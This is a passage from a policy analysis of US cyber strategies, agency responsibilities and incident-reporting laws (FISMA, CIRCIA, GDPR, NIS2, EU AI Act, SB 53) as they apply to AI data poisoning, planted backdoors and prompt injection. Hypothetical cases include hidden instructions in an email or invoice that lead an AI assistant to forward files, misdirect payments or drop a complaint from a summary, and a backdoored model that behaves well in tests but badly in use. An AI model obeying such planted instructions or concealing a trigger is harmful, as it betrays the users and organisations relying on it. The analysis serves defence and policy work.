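### Further apart or closer together

Thomas recommends separating cyber power further from information, for reasons unrelated to AI. Computers control machinery, so an attacker who reaches the controls can do physical damage, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. Joint doctrine placed cyberspace wholly inside the information environment, but by 2012 "information" had come to mean material for human audiences. A commander who combined these two ideas might see hacking as a way to deliver messages and overlook its use against a power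 station.

Thomas proposes to "untether" cyber power from the wider debate and then reconsider how to organise it. Attacks with physical effects may need electrical engineers rather than psychologists, pose different risks to civilians and raise different legal questions. This argument was stronger when Thomas made it, before the 2022 publication, although automated decisions had already returned to the joint function. The concern about what commanders notice does not depend on the definition, because in everyday speech "information" still means something that people read or hear.

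Lin wanted closer ties, and the testimony called for a permanent unit in which specialists from Cyber Command and Special Operations Command would work as equal partners, because the first knew how to deliver a message through networks and the second knew what it should contain. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, since Thomas was mainly concerned with sabotage and Lin with persuasion, and the Pentagon could have separate units for each.

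An AI agent that both reads and acts would strain this arrangement. If an agent that handles email at a waterworks can also adjust the pumps, an attacker could cause physical damage with a well-worded message. An engineer would understand the pumps, and a specialist in language models would understand why the message worked. Both proposals date from before such agents were in common use, and neither assigns this case.

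### Why the military cannot protect the public

Lin told the subcommittee that the Defense Department was "poorly authorized, structured, and equipped" for the information warfare threat to the country as a whole, although it could help with part of it. Lin thought that even a well-organised department could do little for most Americans. Lin defined information warfare as conveying selected information to influence what people feel, believe or do, but considered the term misleading in a military setting because it suggests that the armed forces should take the leading role. Such campaigns are not warfare under the law of war or the United Nations Charter.

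A Pentagon directive forbids the department to aim information operations at audiences in the United States. Lin reads this as ruling out even operations to protect those audiences from a foreign campaign. The directive cites no statute, and many people wrongly trace it to the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which Lin says is irrelevant to the department. But a 2009 law does bar the department from spending money on domestic publicity or propaganda without specific authorisation. Congress or a later defence secretary could relax these limits.

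The First Amendment would remain an obstacle, because foreign and domestic falsehoods mix and it protects much of the domestic share. Lin cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of Facebook posts about the QAnon conspiracy theory in 2020 and early 2021 came from outside the country, with Russia and China the leading sources. Many of the rest came from Americans. Russian media also repeated a claim that left-wing activists had provoked the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The American radio host Rush Limbaugh's show had aired the claim on the day of the attack, so an agency that suppressed it would be suppressing American speech. Offensive operations would not solve this problem, because they do not shield the American public, and authoritarian governments already control much of what their own people read.

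Lin's explanation makes the military's absence look partly deliberate, because legal limits keep soldiers out of domestic argument. The country may still be protected, since a civilian body could have the job. Lin thought the Defense Department could and should defend one group, its own personnel and their families. Joint doctrine at the time did not explicitly acknowledge that an enemy's psychological operations could target American forces. Congress had just called for a programme to train service members and their families on foreign influence campaigns, and Lin suggested adding civics lessons in the department's own schools, which taught more than 70,000 children.

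## US national cyber strategies from 2015 to 2026

If soldiers may not shield the American public from manipulation, the work falls to civilian officials, who received a warning in 2015. In *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, a written statement to a House committee, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, observed that most public discussion of cyber threats concerned confidentiality and availability (Clapper, 2015). He thought that attackers might in future change electronic information "instead of deleting it or disrupting access to it". Officials, executives and investors would then make worse decisions because they could not trust what they read.

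Clapper's examples focused on the theft and destruction of data. They included 21.5 million personal records that hackers took from the government's personnel office, 56 million payment cards exposed at the retailer Home Depot, and a North Korean attack that erased hard drives at Sony Pictures. He gave no example under the heading on integrity, and cautioned that an attacker would have to get past existing checks, such as the monitoring of financial markets. Elsewhere, the statement described a case that would have fitted there, in which Russian hackers had tampered with the products of at least three makers of industrial control systems. As a result, customers downloaded malicious software along with genuine updates.

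Clapper's 2015 warning supports only part of the criticism of cyber doctrine. It shows that the government knew early that it was neglecting integrity, but not that anyone foresaw attackers who change a system's behaviour from outside. Clapper was describing "cyber operations", and at the time a person who wanted to alter a bank's records normally had to get into the bank's computers. Police can treat that break-in as the same crime whether the intruder alters the records or copies them.

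### The same four points in three strategies

The first Trump administration published a national cyber strategy in September 2018, the Biden administration replaced it in March 2023, and the second Trump administration issued its own in March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) counted about 26 pages of substance in the 2018 strategy, 34 in the 2023 strategy and three in the 2026 strategy.

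| | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | A technology to lead in, with unspecified risks | A source of risk, in one sentence, and a subject for research | A defensive tool, an asset to secure and, in foreign products, a danger to users |
| Manipulation of data | A heading on "integrity" above a passage on stolen trade secrets | A remark that encryption certifies the accuracy of information | A promise to secure the data and models behind American AI |
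| Influence operations | A priority action to expose and counter them | Listed as a threat, with no objective of their own | A promise to "unveil and embarrass" them |
| Body named for influence operations | None | None | None |
| Bodies named for defending networks | Mainly the Department of Homeland Security | Many, by task | None |

The White House's *National Cyber Strategy of the United States of America* (2018) gave influence operations the most direct treatment. Two years after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, the administration promised to use all appropriate tools of national power against what it called a flood of online malign influence. It also promised to work with foreign governments, companies, academics and civil society, and to respect civil liberties. The strategy put nobody in charge of this effort, although it gave Homeland Security the job of securing civilian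 federal networks and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of finding encryption that quantum computers could not break.

The administration promised to protect the "confidentiality and integrity of American ideas", but its discussion of data covered only intruders who steal trade secrets. It also encouraged victims to report "intrusions and theft of data", which would not cover a company that had trained a model on poisoned public text.

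The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) has the clearest division of labour. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. The FBI and CISA jointly chair a task force on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for the systems that hold the most sensitive government data. The administration also aimed for "a call to one is a call to all", meaning that whichever agency a victim phones should know which other agency can help. This rule would have helped a developer that discovered a poisoned model if some agency had been responsible for such cases.

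The 2023 strategy gives influence operations less prominence than its predecessor did. The administration listed campaigns "designed to undermine public trust" among the main threats and accused Russia of spreading disinformation, but none of the strategy's 27 objectives specifically addresses the problem. The closest one concerns foreign actors who rent American servers, often through resellers abroad, for crime, espionage and influence operations. The government would help cloud companies spot such customers and make it harder for them to sign up. An advantage of this approach over policing content is that an official can establish who is renting a server under a false identity without judging whether the content of the website on it is true.

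AI was a minor subject in the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which was published about three months after ChatGPT's release. The strategy stated that AI systems could "act in ways unexpected to even their own creators". It asked federal research agencies to look for vulnerabilities in AI, but assigned no agency to deal with attacks on AI systems.

### A close reading of the 2026 strategy

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) does not use the word "integrity". Its language is about break-ins. The administration wants to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems", deter intrusions into federal networks, and deny adversaries "initial access", the security term for an intruder's first foothold. The doctrine is not strictly breach-centred, because it aims to act before a breach, but a breach is still what officials are trying to prevent,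 and posting poisoned text on a public website does not involve one.

The administration promises to secure "the data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI". Read broadly, this could cover data poisoning, since corrupted training data is not secure. But the surrounding sentences suggest that the promise is mostly about theft. The passage opens with protecting America's intellectual advantage, and data centres are the only part of the AI industry it singles out. The difference matters because the FBI already handles theft, whereas a poisoned dataset might fall to CISA, NIST or no agency. The administration did not name an agency to carry out this promise or anything else in the strategy.

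In one sentence, the administration undertakes to "call out and frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor, spy on and mislead their users. This threat involves no intrusion, because people install a Chinese chatbot willingly and it can give them slanted answers without breaching any system. The claim that American strategists see only intrusions as threats is therefore too strong.

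The administration promises to counter influence operations by unveiling and embarrassing online propaganda. This requires finding an operation, gathering enough evidence to attribute it to a foreign government, and deciding to publish. The strategy also does not indicate whose operations officials have in mind. Ferren points out in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the administration did not discuss China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a cyber threat, although both earlier strategies name all four.

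### The offices that closed in 2025

The administration had closed or cut back most of the offices that exposed influence operations by the time it promised to expose them. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, President Trump signed an executive order on free speech and federal censorship. In it, he accused the previous government of suppressing Americans' speech under the pretext of fighting misinformation, and he forbade officials to do so again. The closures and cutbacks took place over the next seven months.

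The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017 to investigate covert foreign campaigns and warn the companies whose platforms carried them, was the first to be closed. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025, her first day in office, in a memorandum on charging policy. Her stated reasons were to free resources for more pressing priorities and to end the risk of officials abusing their powers. She did not name a successor. She also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people working for foreign governments to declare it, only where the conduct resembled traditional espionage. Five months earlier, prosecutors had used that law against two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, whom they accused of secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that made videos for American audiences.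 It is doubtful that they would bring the same charge today.

CISA had run a web page answering false rumours about how voting works and had helped local election offices secure their equipment. Later in February, it put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave, and its acting director, Bridget Bean, paused its election-security work for a review, citing the president's order. It also stopped funding a centre through which election offices shared warnings about attacks. The order was about speech, but these cuts also affected the protection of voting machines, which is plainly cyber defence in the engineering sense.

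In 2016 Congress wrote the State Department's Global Engagement Center into law to expose and counter foreign propaganda, but it let that authority lapse in December 2024. The department moved the staff to a smaller office for countering foreign information manipulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office on 16 April 2025, saying it had cost more than $50 million a year and had been used to silence Americans. He announced no replacement.

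The last of the four was the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which pooled the intelligence agencies' analysis of such campaigns. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40 per cent and move the centre's core work into other units. Her office called the centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship. This is the only one of the four cases in which the government said where the work would go. The plan also cut back a centre for cyber intelligence that Clapper had been setting up in 2015.

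The government closed these offices deliberately because it judged that they endangered free speech, not because officials overlooked a threat that involved no intrusion. That decision is harder to reconcile with the 2026 strategy, whose promise to expose foreign propaganda implies that the administration considered it worth pursuing.

### Did the later documents fill the gaps?

The best defence of the 2026 strategy is that it was deliberately short. Sean Cairncross, who as national cyber director ran the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, told a conference months before its release that it would not be "a 100-page document that has charts" (ExecutiveGov, *Sean Cairncross on Upcoming National Cybersecurity Strategy*, 2025). He wanted it to set a posture and leave the details to other documents. The Cipher Brief (2026) likewise expects agencies to get specific tasks from signed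 executive orders rather than strategies.

The Biden administration also left much of the detail of its 2023 strategy to an implementation plan. It published the plan four months later, with more than 65 initiatives and a responsible agency for each. If the Trump administration had published a similar plan after its strategy, the missing names would be a matter of drafting style.

The Record reports that in November 2025 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of pairing the Trump administration's cyber strategy with a list of action items. Five days after the strategy's release on 6 March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that no implementation plan appeared to have accompanied it. A month after the release, according to CyberScoop, congressional staff were still waiting for the plan, and Cairncross was telling an audience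 to expect more executive orders. *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the think tank CSIS, adds that a plan exists but that much of it is classified.

A secret plan might well assign an intelligence agency to track influence operations. It would help victims of data poisoning much less, because they are private companies that need to know whom to call. Congressional staff and voters would also be unable to check whether an assignment existed.

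The administration published several follow-on documents, none of them a general plan. It issued an order on fraud and cybercrime on the same day as the strategy. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a broader order to strengthen cyber defences with AI and to work with industry on deploying AI securely (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary in the AI law and policy database AGORA, lists instructions to the Committee on National Security Systems, the Secretary of War, and Homeland Security. The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and a programme of classified tests for AI models. The clearinghouse lets government and companies share what they know, so it might in time receive reports of poisoned data.

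The order's criminal provisions are narrower. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order creates no new offence but tells the attorney general to prioritise AI-enabled intrusions and AI-assisted crimes under three existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

Prosecutors can use the wire-fraud statute against manipulation of AI systems for profit, because it punishes schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic networks, even if no one breaks into a computer. It would probably cover a criminal who hid instructions in an online invoice to make a company's AI agent pay the wrong account. A foreign agent who filled the web with false stories for chatbots to repeat would probably fall outside it, because the aim would be to change political opinions rather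 than to obtain money or property.

### The FBI's strategy of September 2026

The FBI's Cyber Strategy, published in September 2026, is the most detailed public successor to the March strategy. The FBI describes it as putting the president's strategy into operation wherever the bureau has authority. It assigns specific tasks to a named agency, as Cairncross's defenders said later documents would.

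Those tasks concern intrusions. The first of the bureau's 14 objectives is "Investigate Cyber Intrusions", and others include attributing attacks, helping victims quickly, sharing intelligence and recruiting specialists. None is about influence operations or the corruption of AI systems. The bureau describes AI as a way for attackers to break in faster and with less skill, and as a tool for its own investigators. Its list of the presidential aims it will carry out includes shaping adversaries' behaviour, helping infrastructure owners defend their networks, protecting American innovators and building a workforce, but omits the promise to unveil influence operations.

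The FBI's powers extend beyond its plan. Besides the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the plan cites Executive Order 12333, under which the FBI protects the country against espionage and sabotage carried out for foreign powers. Sabotage does not require unauthorised access. If agents learned that a foreign intelligence service had paid somebody to put text meant to weaken American AI models in public code repositories, they could open a counterintelligence case without first deciding whether anyone had hacked anything. The order would not help against a lone researcher or a criminal gang with no foreign sponsor.

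The omission of influence operations from the FBI's strategy is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the Cyber Division wrote the strategy, while the disbanded task force belonged to the Counterintelligence Division. That division's agents may still pursue individual foreign operatives, but in 2025 the bureau lost its standing team that looked for influence campaigns.

### Five agencies in late 2026

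Two cases help show which agencies pass the tests of duty, legal power and means to notice. In the first, an American developer discovers that a stranger has planted a backdoor in its new model through public code repositories. In the second, a foreign government runs dozens of fake local newspapers whose false stories appear in chatbots' answers.

CISA plausibly has a duty in the case of the poisoned model if the developer counts as critical infrastructure. Its powers over private companies are mostly advisory, and it relies heavily on reports from victims, so much depends on how reporting laws define an incident. The agency has also weakened. Ferren wrote that it had lost about a third of its workforce and had no Senate-confirmed director, and in November DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that the administration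 was still looking for permanent leadership. After the events of 2025, its staff are unlikely to take on the case of the imitation newspapers voluntarily.

The FBI has the strongest legal power, and a clear duty to act where there is an intrusion or a foreign sponsor, but it has difficulty detecting these threats. The developer might not call, since nobody stole or broke into anything, and an agent who took the call would have to recognise odd software output as possible sabotage. The FBI could act against the imitation newspapers if it found secret payments or false identities, but it no longer has a team assigned to search for them.

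NIST best understands the technical problem. In March 2025 it published a detailed classification of attacks on machine learning, covering both data poisoning and prompt injection. In June 2025 its parent, the Commerce Department, gave NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of assessing foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence. That September the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre was therefore already doing what the 2026 strategy promises to do about foreign AI platforms that mislead their users. However, NIST cannot compel developers to act, and it does not investigate attackers.

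The NSA comes closest to being the body responsible for dealing with poisoned AI models, but only for part of the government. Its director is the national manager for the systems that handle military and intelligence secrets, and a presidential memorandum of January 2022 let the agency issue binding directives about them. If a poisoned model turned up on one of these systems, the NSA would have the duty and power to act, and good means of detecting it. It can only advise commercial developers. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies published joint guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI, including a section on maliciously modified data. The guidance covers how companies can protect themselves but does not identify which agency will investigate if those protections fail.

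The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026. Its heads are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The pairing makes some sense for information threats. Clayton can see foreign intelligence, including what remains of the analysis of influence campaigns, and the commission can act against American companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading customers about a product. Neither has general authority over foreign propagandists or people who post code anonymously.

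The task force's published role is also modest. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Trump's announcement, quoted in Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), gives it the job of coordinating "the federal government's engagement" with such groups. Geller also found no sign that the project involves CISA, which already has working relationships with infrastructure operators. A coordinator can settle which agency should take a poisoning case, which would be a real improvement, but it cannot give that agency a power that Congress has not granted.

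National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the official best placed to sort out these assignments, left in November. He was leading implementation of the March strategy until the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, whom Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, describes as acting director. Accounts of why he was replaced differ. Matishak writes that the presidential adviser Stephen Miller reportedly thought Cairncross lacked the credentials, while Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, attributes his departure to clashes with other officials over AI security.

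Several agencies could help the developer with the poisoned model, and the FBI could investigate if a foreign sponsor were involved. The imitation newspapers are a harder case, because no agency has a public assignment to look for them, and the people most likely to notice them are outside government. NewsGuard's analysts, who caught chatbots repeating Storm-1516's stories, can expose an operation much as the strategy promises to do, but they have no legal duty to continue and can stop whenever their customers lose interest.

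## What incident-reporting laws count as an incident

CISA and the FBI mostly learn of an attack on a company when the victim tells them. Incident-reporting laws determine which victims must report, how quickly, and to whom. If those laws covered only break-ins and stolen data, companies would not have to report a poisoned model, and even an agency with a clear duty and strong powers might never learn of it.

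Two American federal laws cover computer security in general. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) applies to government agencies, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will apply to organisations such as power companies and large hospitals. Every state also has a breach-notification law for personal data, of which California's is the oldest and fairly typical. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers the security of organisations in 18 sectors, from energy to public administration. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add duties for AI developers.

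| Law | Who reports | To whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Federal agencies | CISA | Within an hour |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| California breach law | Businesses that hold personal data | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days |
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | National data protection authority | 72 hours |
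| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | National cyber response team or regulator | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | The model's developer | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
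| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing them. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many organisations that commented on the proposal wanted a narrower rule, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, expect changes after CISA's June meetings.

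### Most of the definitions include integrity

FISMA's definition of an incident in the U.S. Code includes threats to integrity, confidentiality or availability, as well as violations of the law or of an agency's security or acceptable-use policies. An employee's misuse of a system therefore counts even when no outsider is involved. The definition covers imminent danger as well as actual damage.

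Congress built CIRCIA on a nearly identical definition, which the U.S. Code (2024) now lists among its general homeland security terms. In the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), Congress narrowed that definition by leaving out events that endanger a system but have not yet harmed it. The narrower definition includes any cyber incident that leads to "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

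European lawmakers also included integrity. NIS2 defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that depend on networks. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. The alteration may be accidental, so a hospital whose faulty software overwrites patients' allergy records may have to report a breach even if there was no attacker.

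The word "integrity" appears in California's breach law, which covers "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data that compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information. SB 53 lists "modification" of a model's weights alongside access and theft, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York copied the wording.

The EU AI Act is the exception because it defines a serious incident by its results. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A poisoned model could cause any of these harms, so the definition can cover integrity failures, but corruption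 that causes none of them does not qualify.

Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic wrote integrity into general security laws, in some cases long before the poisoning of chatbots became a concern. This is substantial evidence that states did not simply forget it.

### What sets off the duty to report

A law can mention integrity and still rarely require anyone to report its loss. California's breach law mentions integrity only as something the acquisition of data can compromise, and the duty to report begins only when someone has acquired data. An intruder who changes a thousand patients' blood types without copying anything has damaged the integrity of the records but has arguably acquired nothing. New York widened its breach law in 2019 to cover unauthorised access as well as acquisition, so it would apply to this intrusion.

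CIRCIA is much broader because its reporting duty depends on the loss rather than the method. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* explains that under the 2024 proposal an incident would be substantial "regardless of its cause" if it led to a substantial loss of integrity. The duty would apply even if the organisation had not found a stolen password or a malicious program.

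The proposal kept FISMA's phrase "without lawful authority". The phrase applies to the act of jeopardising a system, so it can cover text that someone was allowed to post on a public website, because permission to post doesn't include permission to corrupt somebody else's software. Similarly, a security team would treat a phishing email as an attack even though anyone may send email to the company. On this reading, poisoning and prompt injection can both be incidents. No court has had occasion to settle the point under CIRCIA.

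CIRCIA requires an organisation to report an incident only if it caused an actual loss, while NIS2 also covers events capable of causing severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. An energy company that found a dormant backdoor in its control software would therefore have a better reason to report it in Europe than in the United States. The GDPR also has a low threshold, since organisations must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, but it covers only security breaches that affect personal data.

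The American AI laws have the highest thresholds. SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Theft or modification of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it arises from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's amended act has the same list of incidents and the same figures (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

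Suppose a poisoned coding model inserts weaknesses into many companies' software, and criminals use them to cause $900 million of damage. The developer would not have to report this to California because the damage is below the threshold. Even $2 billion in damage might not require a report, because the model itself must also have done something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A programmer who read and accepted the insecure code arguably provided that oversight.

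SB 53 also excludes risks from information a model outputs if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere. This exclusion would cover most cases in which a chatbot repeats a story from a fake newspaper, since the newspaper has already published it.

These limits follow from the purpose of the laws. California's legislature wanted to hear about disasters, and a low threshold would have brought in thousands of reports about ordinary faults. Another part of SB 53 does address integrity, by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. This lets the state check what a company promises to do about tampering, though it may never learn that tampering took place.

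### The European code of practice

The EU has a separate binding rule for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

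The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. The list of example breaches is explicitly open, so an intruder altering the weights without stealing anything could also count.

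Two provisions of the code would help with attacks that involve no intrusion. A final report must include a root cause analysis covering the inputs that contributed to the incident, which should reveal an instruction hidden in a document. Developers must also make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents, which matters because the first person to notice a corrupted answer may not work for the developer.

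For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets similar reporting deadlines. It also forbids the provider to alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation before telling the authorities. This rule is useful in poisoning cases, because a developer's natural response is to retrain the model, which may destroy the evidence. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and without those rules the reporting duty would apply to little.

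### Five events under the laws

This hypothetical example involves a large AI developer that sells its models in the United States and Europe, and a hospital and an ordinary company on each continent. First, an intruder copies the weights of the developer's newest model. Second, an intruder enters a hospital's network and changes patients' blood types without copying the records. Third, the developer trains a model on poisoned text that someone posted online, and later discovers a backdoor that nobody has yet used. Fourth, a company's AI assistant obeys a hidden instruction in an email and forwards customers' files to a stranger. Fifth, foreign operators post a deepfake, a realistic fake video, in which a minister announces a bank closure. Nobody has died or been injured in any of these events.

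| Event | FISMA and CIRCIA | California breach law | GDPR and NIS2 | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | None due yet; under CIRCIA, probably the developer to CISA | No | Possibly, the developer to a national authority | Yes, the developer to the AI Office | No |
| Altered hospital records | Yes, a federal hospital to CISA; other large hospitals under CIRCIA | Doubtful | Yes, the hospital to the data protection and cyber authorities | No | No |
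| Poisoned training text | Doubtful, even under CIRCIA | No | Doubtful | Only after serious harm, the developer to the AI Office | No |
| Email that misdirects an assistant | Yes, a federal agency to CISA; others under CIRCIA if the loss is substantial | Yes, the company to its customers if the files hold listed personal details | Yes, the company to the data protection authority | Only after serious harm | No |
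| Deepfake of a minister | No | No | No | No | No |

The laws differ most on the theft of model weights. A developer that has signed the European code must make its first report within five days of learning that its model is involved. California requires a report to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, and a developer will rarely be able to find out what a foreign intelligence service did with its copy. European privacy regulators hold that some models retain personal data from their training, so the theft of such a model could also be a GDPR breach. NIS2 might apply if the developer counts as a cloud provider.

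The European laws work as intended for the altered hospital records. The hospital must report the alteration even though the intruder took nothing, and must tell the cyber authority within 24 hours if the event is significant. Wrong blood types surely make it significant. The California breach law fits this case poorly, but federal health privacy rules partly make up for that. They treat unpermitted access to patient records as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The intruder had to open the records to change them, so the hospital would probably have to tell the patients and the US health department.

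These laws barely cover poisoned training text. One test under SB 53 is whether anyone modified the weights without authorisation. An outsider chose some of the text, but the weights came from a training run that the developer fully authorised. SB 53 also counts cases where a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This clause might apply to a backdoored model that behaves well in every test and badly in use, but such a model is following a trigger that a stranger planted, and it is unclear whether that amounts to deceiving the developer.

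CIRCIA is more likely to cover the poisoned model, if the final rule applies to AI developers. Even then, it would be hard to show an actual and substantial loss of integrity while the backdoor remains unused. One can argue that the model has already lost its integrity because it no longer does what its developer intended. A company's lawyers could answer that a model has many unwanted behaviours and that this one has so far harmed nobody.

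There is a good case for reporting the poisoning at this stage, because several developers may collect the same public text and the first to find the backdoor could warn the others. When CISA announced a new reporting form, Chris Butera, a senior official there, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection," as Mascellino reports. But developers routinely discard huge quantities of bad text, and a duty to report every suspicious page would produce more noise than useful warnings. A sensible threshold would be a backdoor that survived into a finished model, whether or not anyone had used it. None of these laws sets that threshold, although a developer may report voluntarily to CISA and have the information protected from disclosure.

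The laws cover the attack that hid an instruction in an email, even though the sender never entered the company's network. The company disclosed personal data without authority, which is enough under the GDPR. The method matters so little that the company might not mention it in its report.

The result changes if the same email tells the assistant to leave one complaint out of a weekly summary. The assistant discloses nothing and the stored complaint is unaltered, so the GDPR probably does not apply. The loss would rarely be large enough for NIS2 or CIRCIA either. But FISMA, which covers US federal agencies, sets no minimum size for an incident, and a summary that an outsider has secretly edited plausibly jeopardises the integrity of an agency's information. An American civil servant may therefore have to report an event that a European company could lawfully ignore, although European rules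 are usually considered stricter.

Nobody has to report a deepfake posted from a new account, because no organisation's system has failed. If the operators had hacked a ministry's account to post the same video, the alarm would be much the same, but the ministry would have an incident to report in Europe, as would an American department under FISMA. In CIRCIA, Congress listed harm to "public confidence" among the effects that make a cyber incident significant, but there must be a cyber incident first.

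European law also addresses deepfakes outside incident reporting. The AI Act requires publishers of deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, though foreign operators are unlikely to comply. Under the code of practice, developers should consider democratic processes when they identify risks, and must assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The code has no reporting deadline for manipulation itself, so a deadline would apply to a deepfake only if the developer whose tool produced it connected it to serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Leaving deepfakes out of incident reporting is defensible in principle, since officials who collected reports of false videos would have to judge political speech.

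### How breach statistics treat integrity

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes an annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* that companies and journalists cite widely. The report defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. The 2025 edition covered 22,052 incidents, of which 12,195 were breaches. The altered blood types would count as an incident, but as a breach only if investigators confirmed that the intruder had also seen the records.

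Many of the report's best-known findings, such as the share of cases that involve human error, cover only breaches. Readers who treat these findings as describing all attacks will see mostly stolen data, because the definition of a breach excludes everything else.

The underlying data is less biased against integrity than the headlines. Verizon's analysts code each incident with a public vocabulary called VERIS, in which installing malicious software on a machine and tricking a person into doing something are both losses of integrity. Many ordinary phishing and ransomware cases therefore carry the integrity label. Verizon's data could be used to show that integrity attacks are common, but most of the cases would involve compromised laptops and deceived employees. Few would involve altered records, the kind of attack that Clapper warned about in 2015, and a poisoned model would be hard to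 find at all.

Official American figures also don't show how many incidents corrupted data. The White House budget office's yearly FISMA report sorts federal incidents mainly by how they happened, such as through email, the web, lost equipment or improper use by authorised people. Agencies reported about 32,000 incidents in the 2023 fiscal year, and improper use was the largest category.

In its 2012 guide to handling incidents, NIST suggested that organisations record the effect on information as a privacy breach, a proprietary breach or an "integrity loss". The guidelines that Homeland Security issued to agencies in 2017 had a longer list, with entries for stolen private data, stolen credentials and destroyed systems, but none for altered records. An agency could still report an alteration in its own words, but it would not appear in any table built on the categories. Congress had defined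 an incident in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the 2017 list mainly covered confidentiality and availability.

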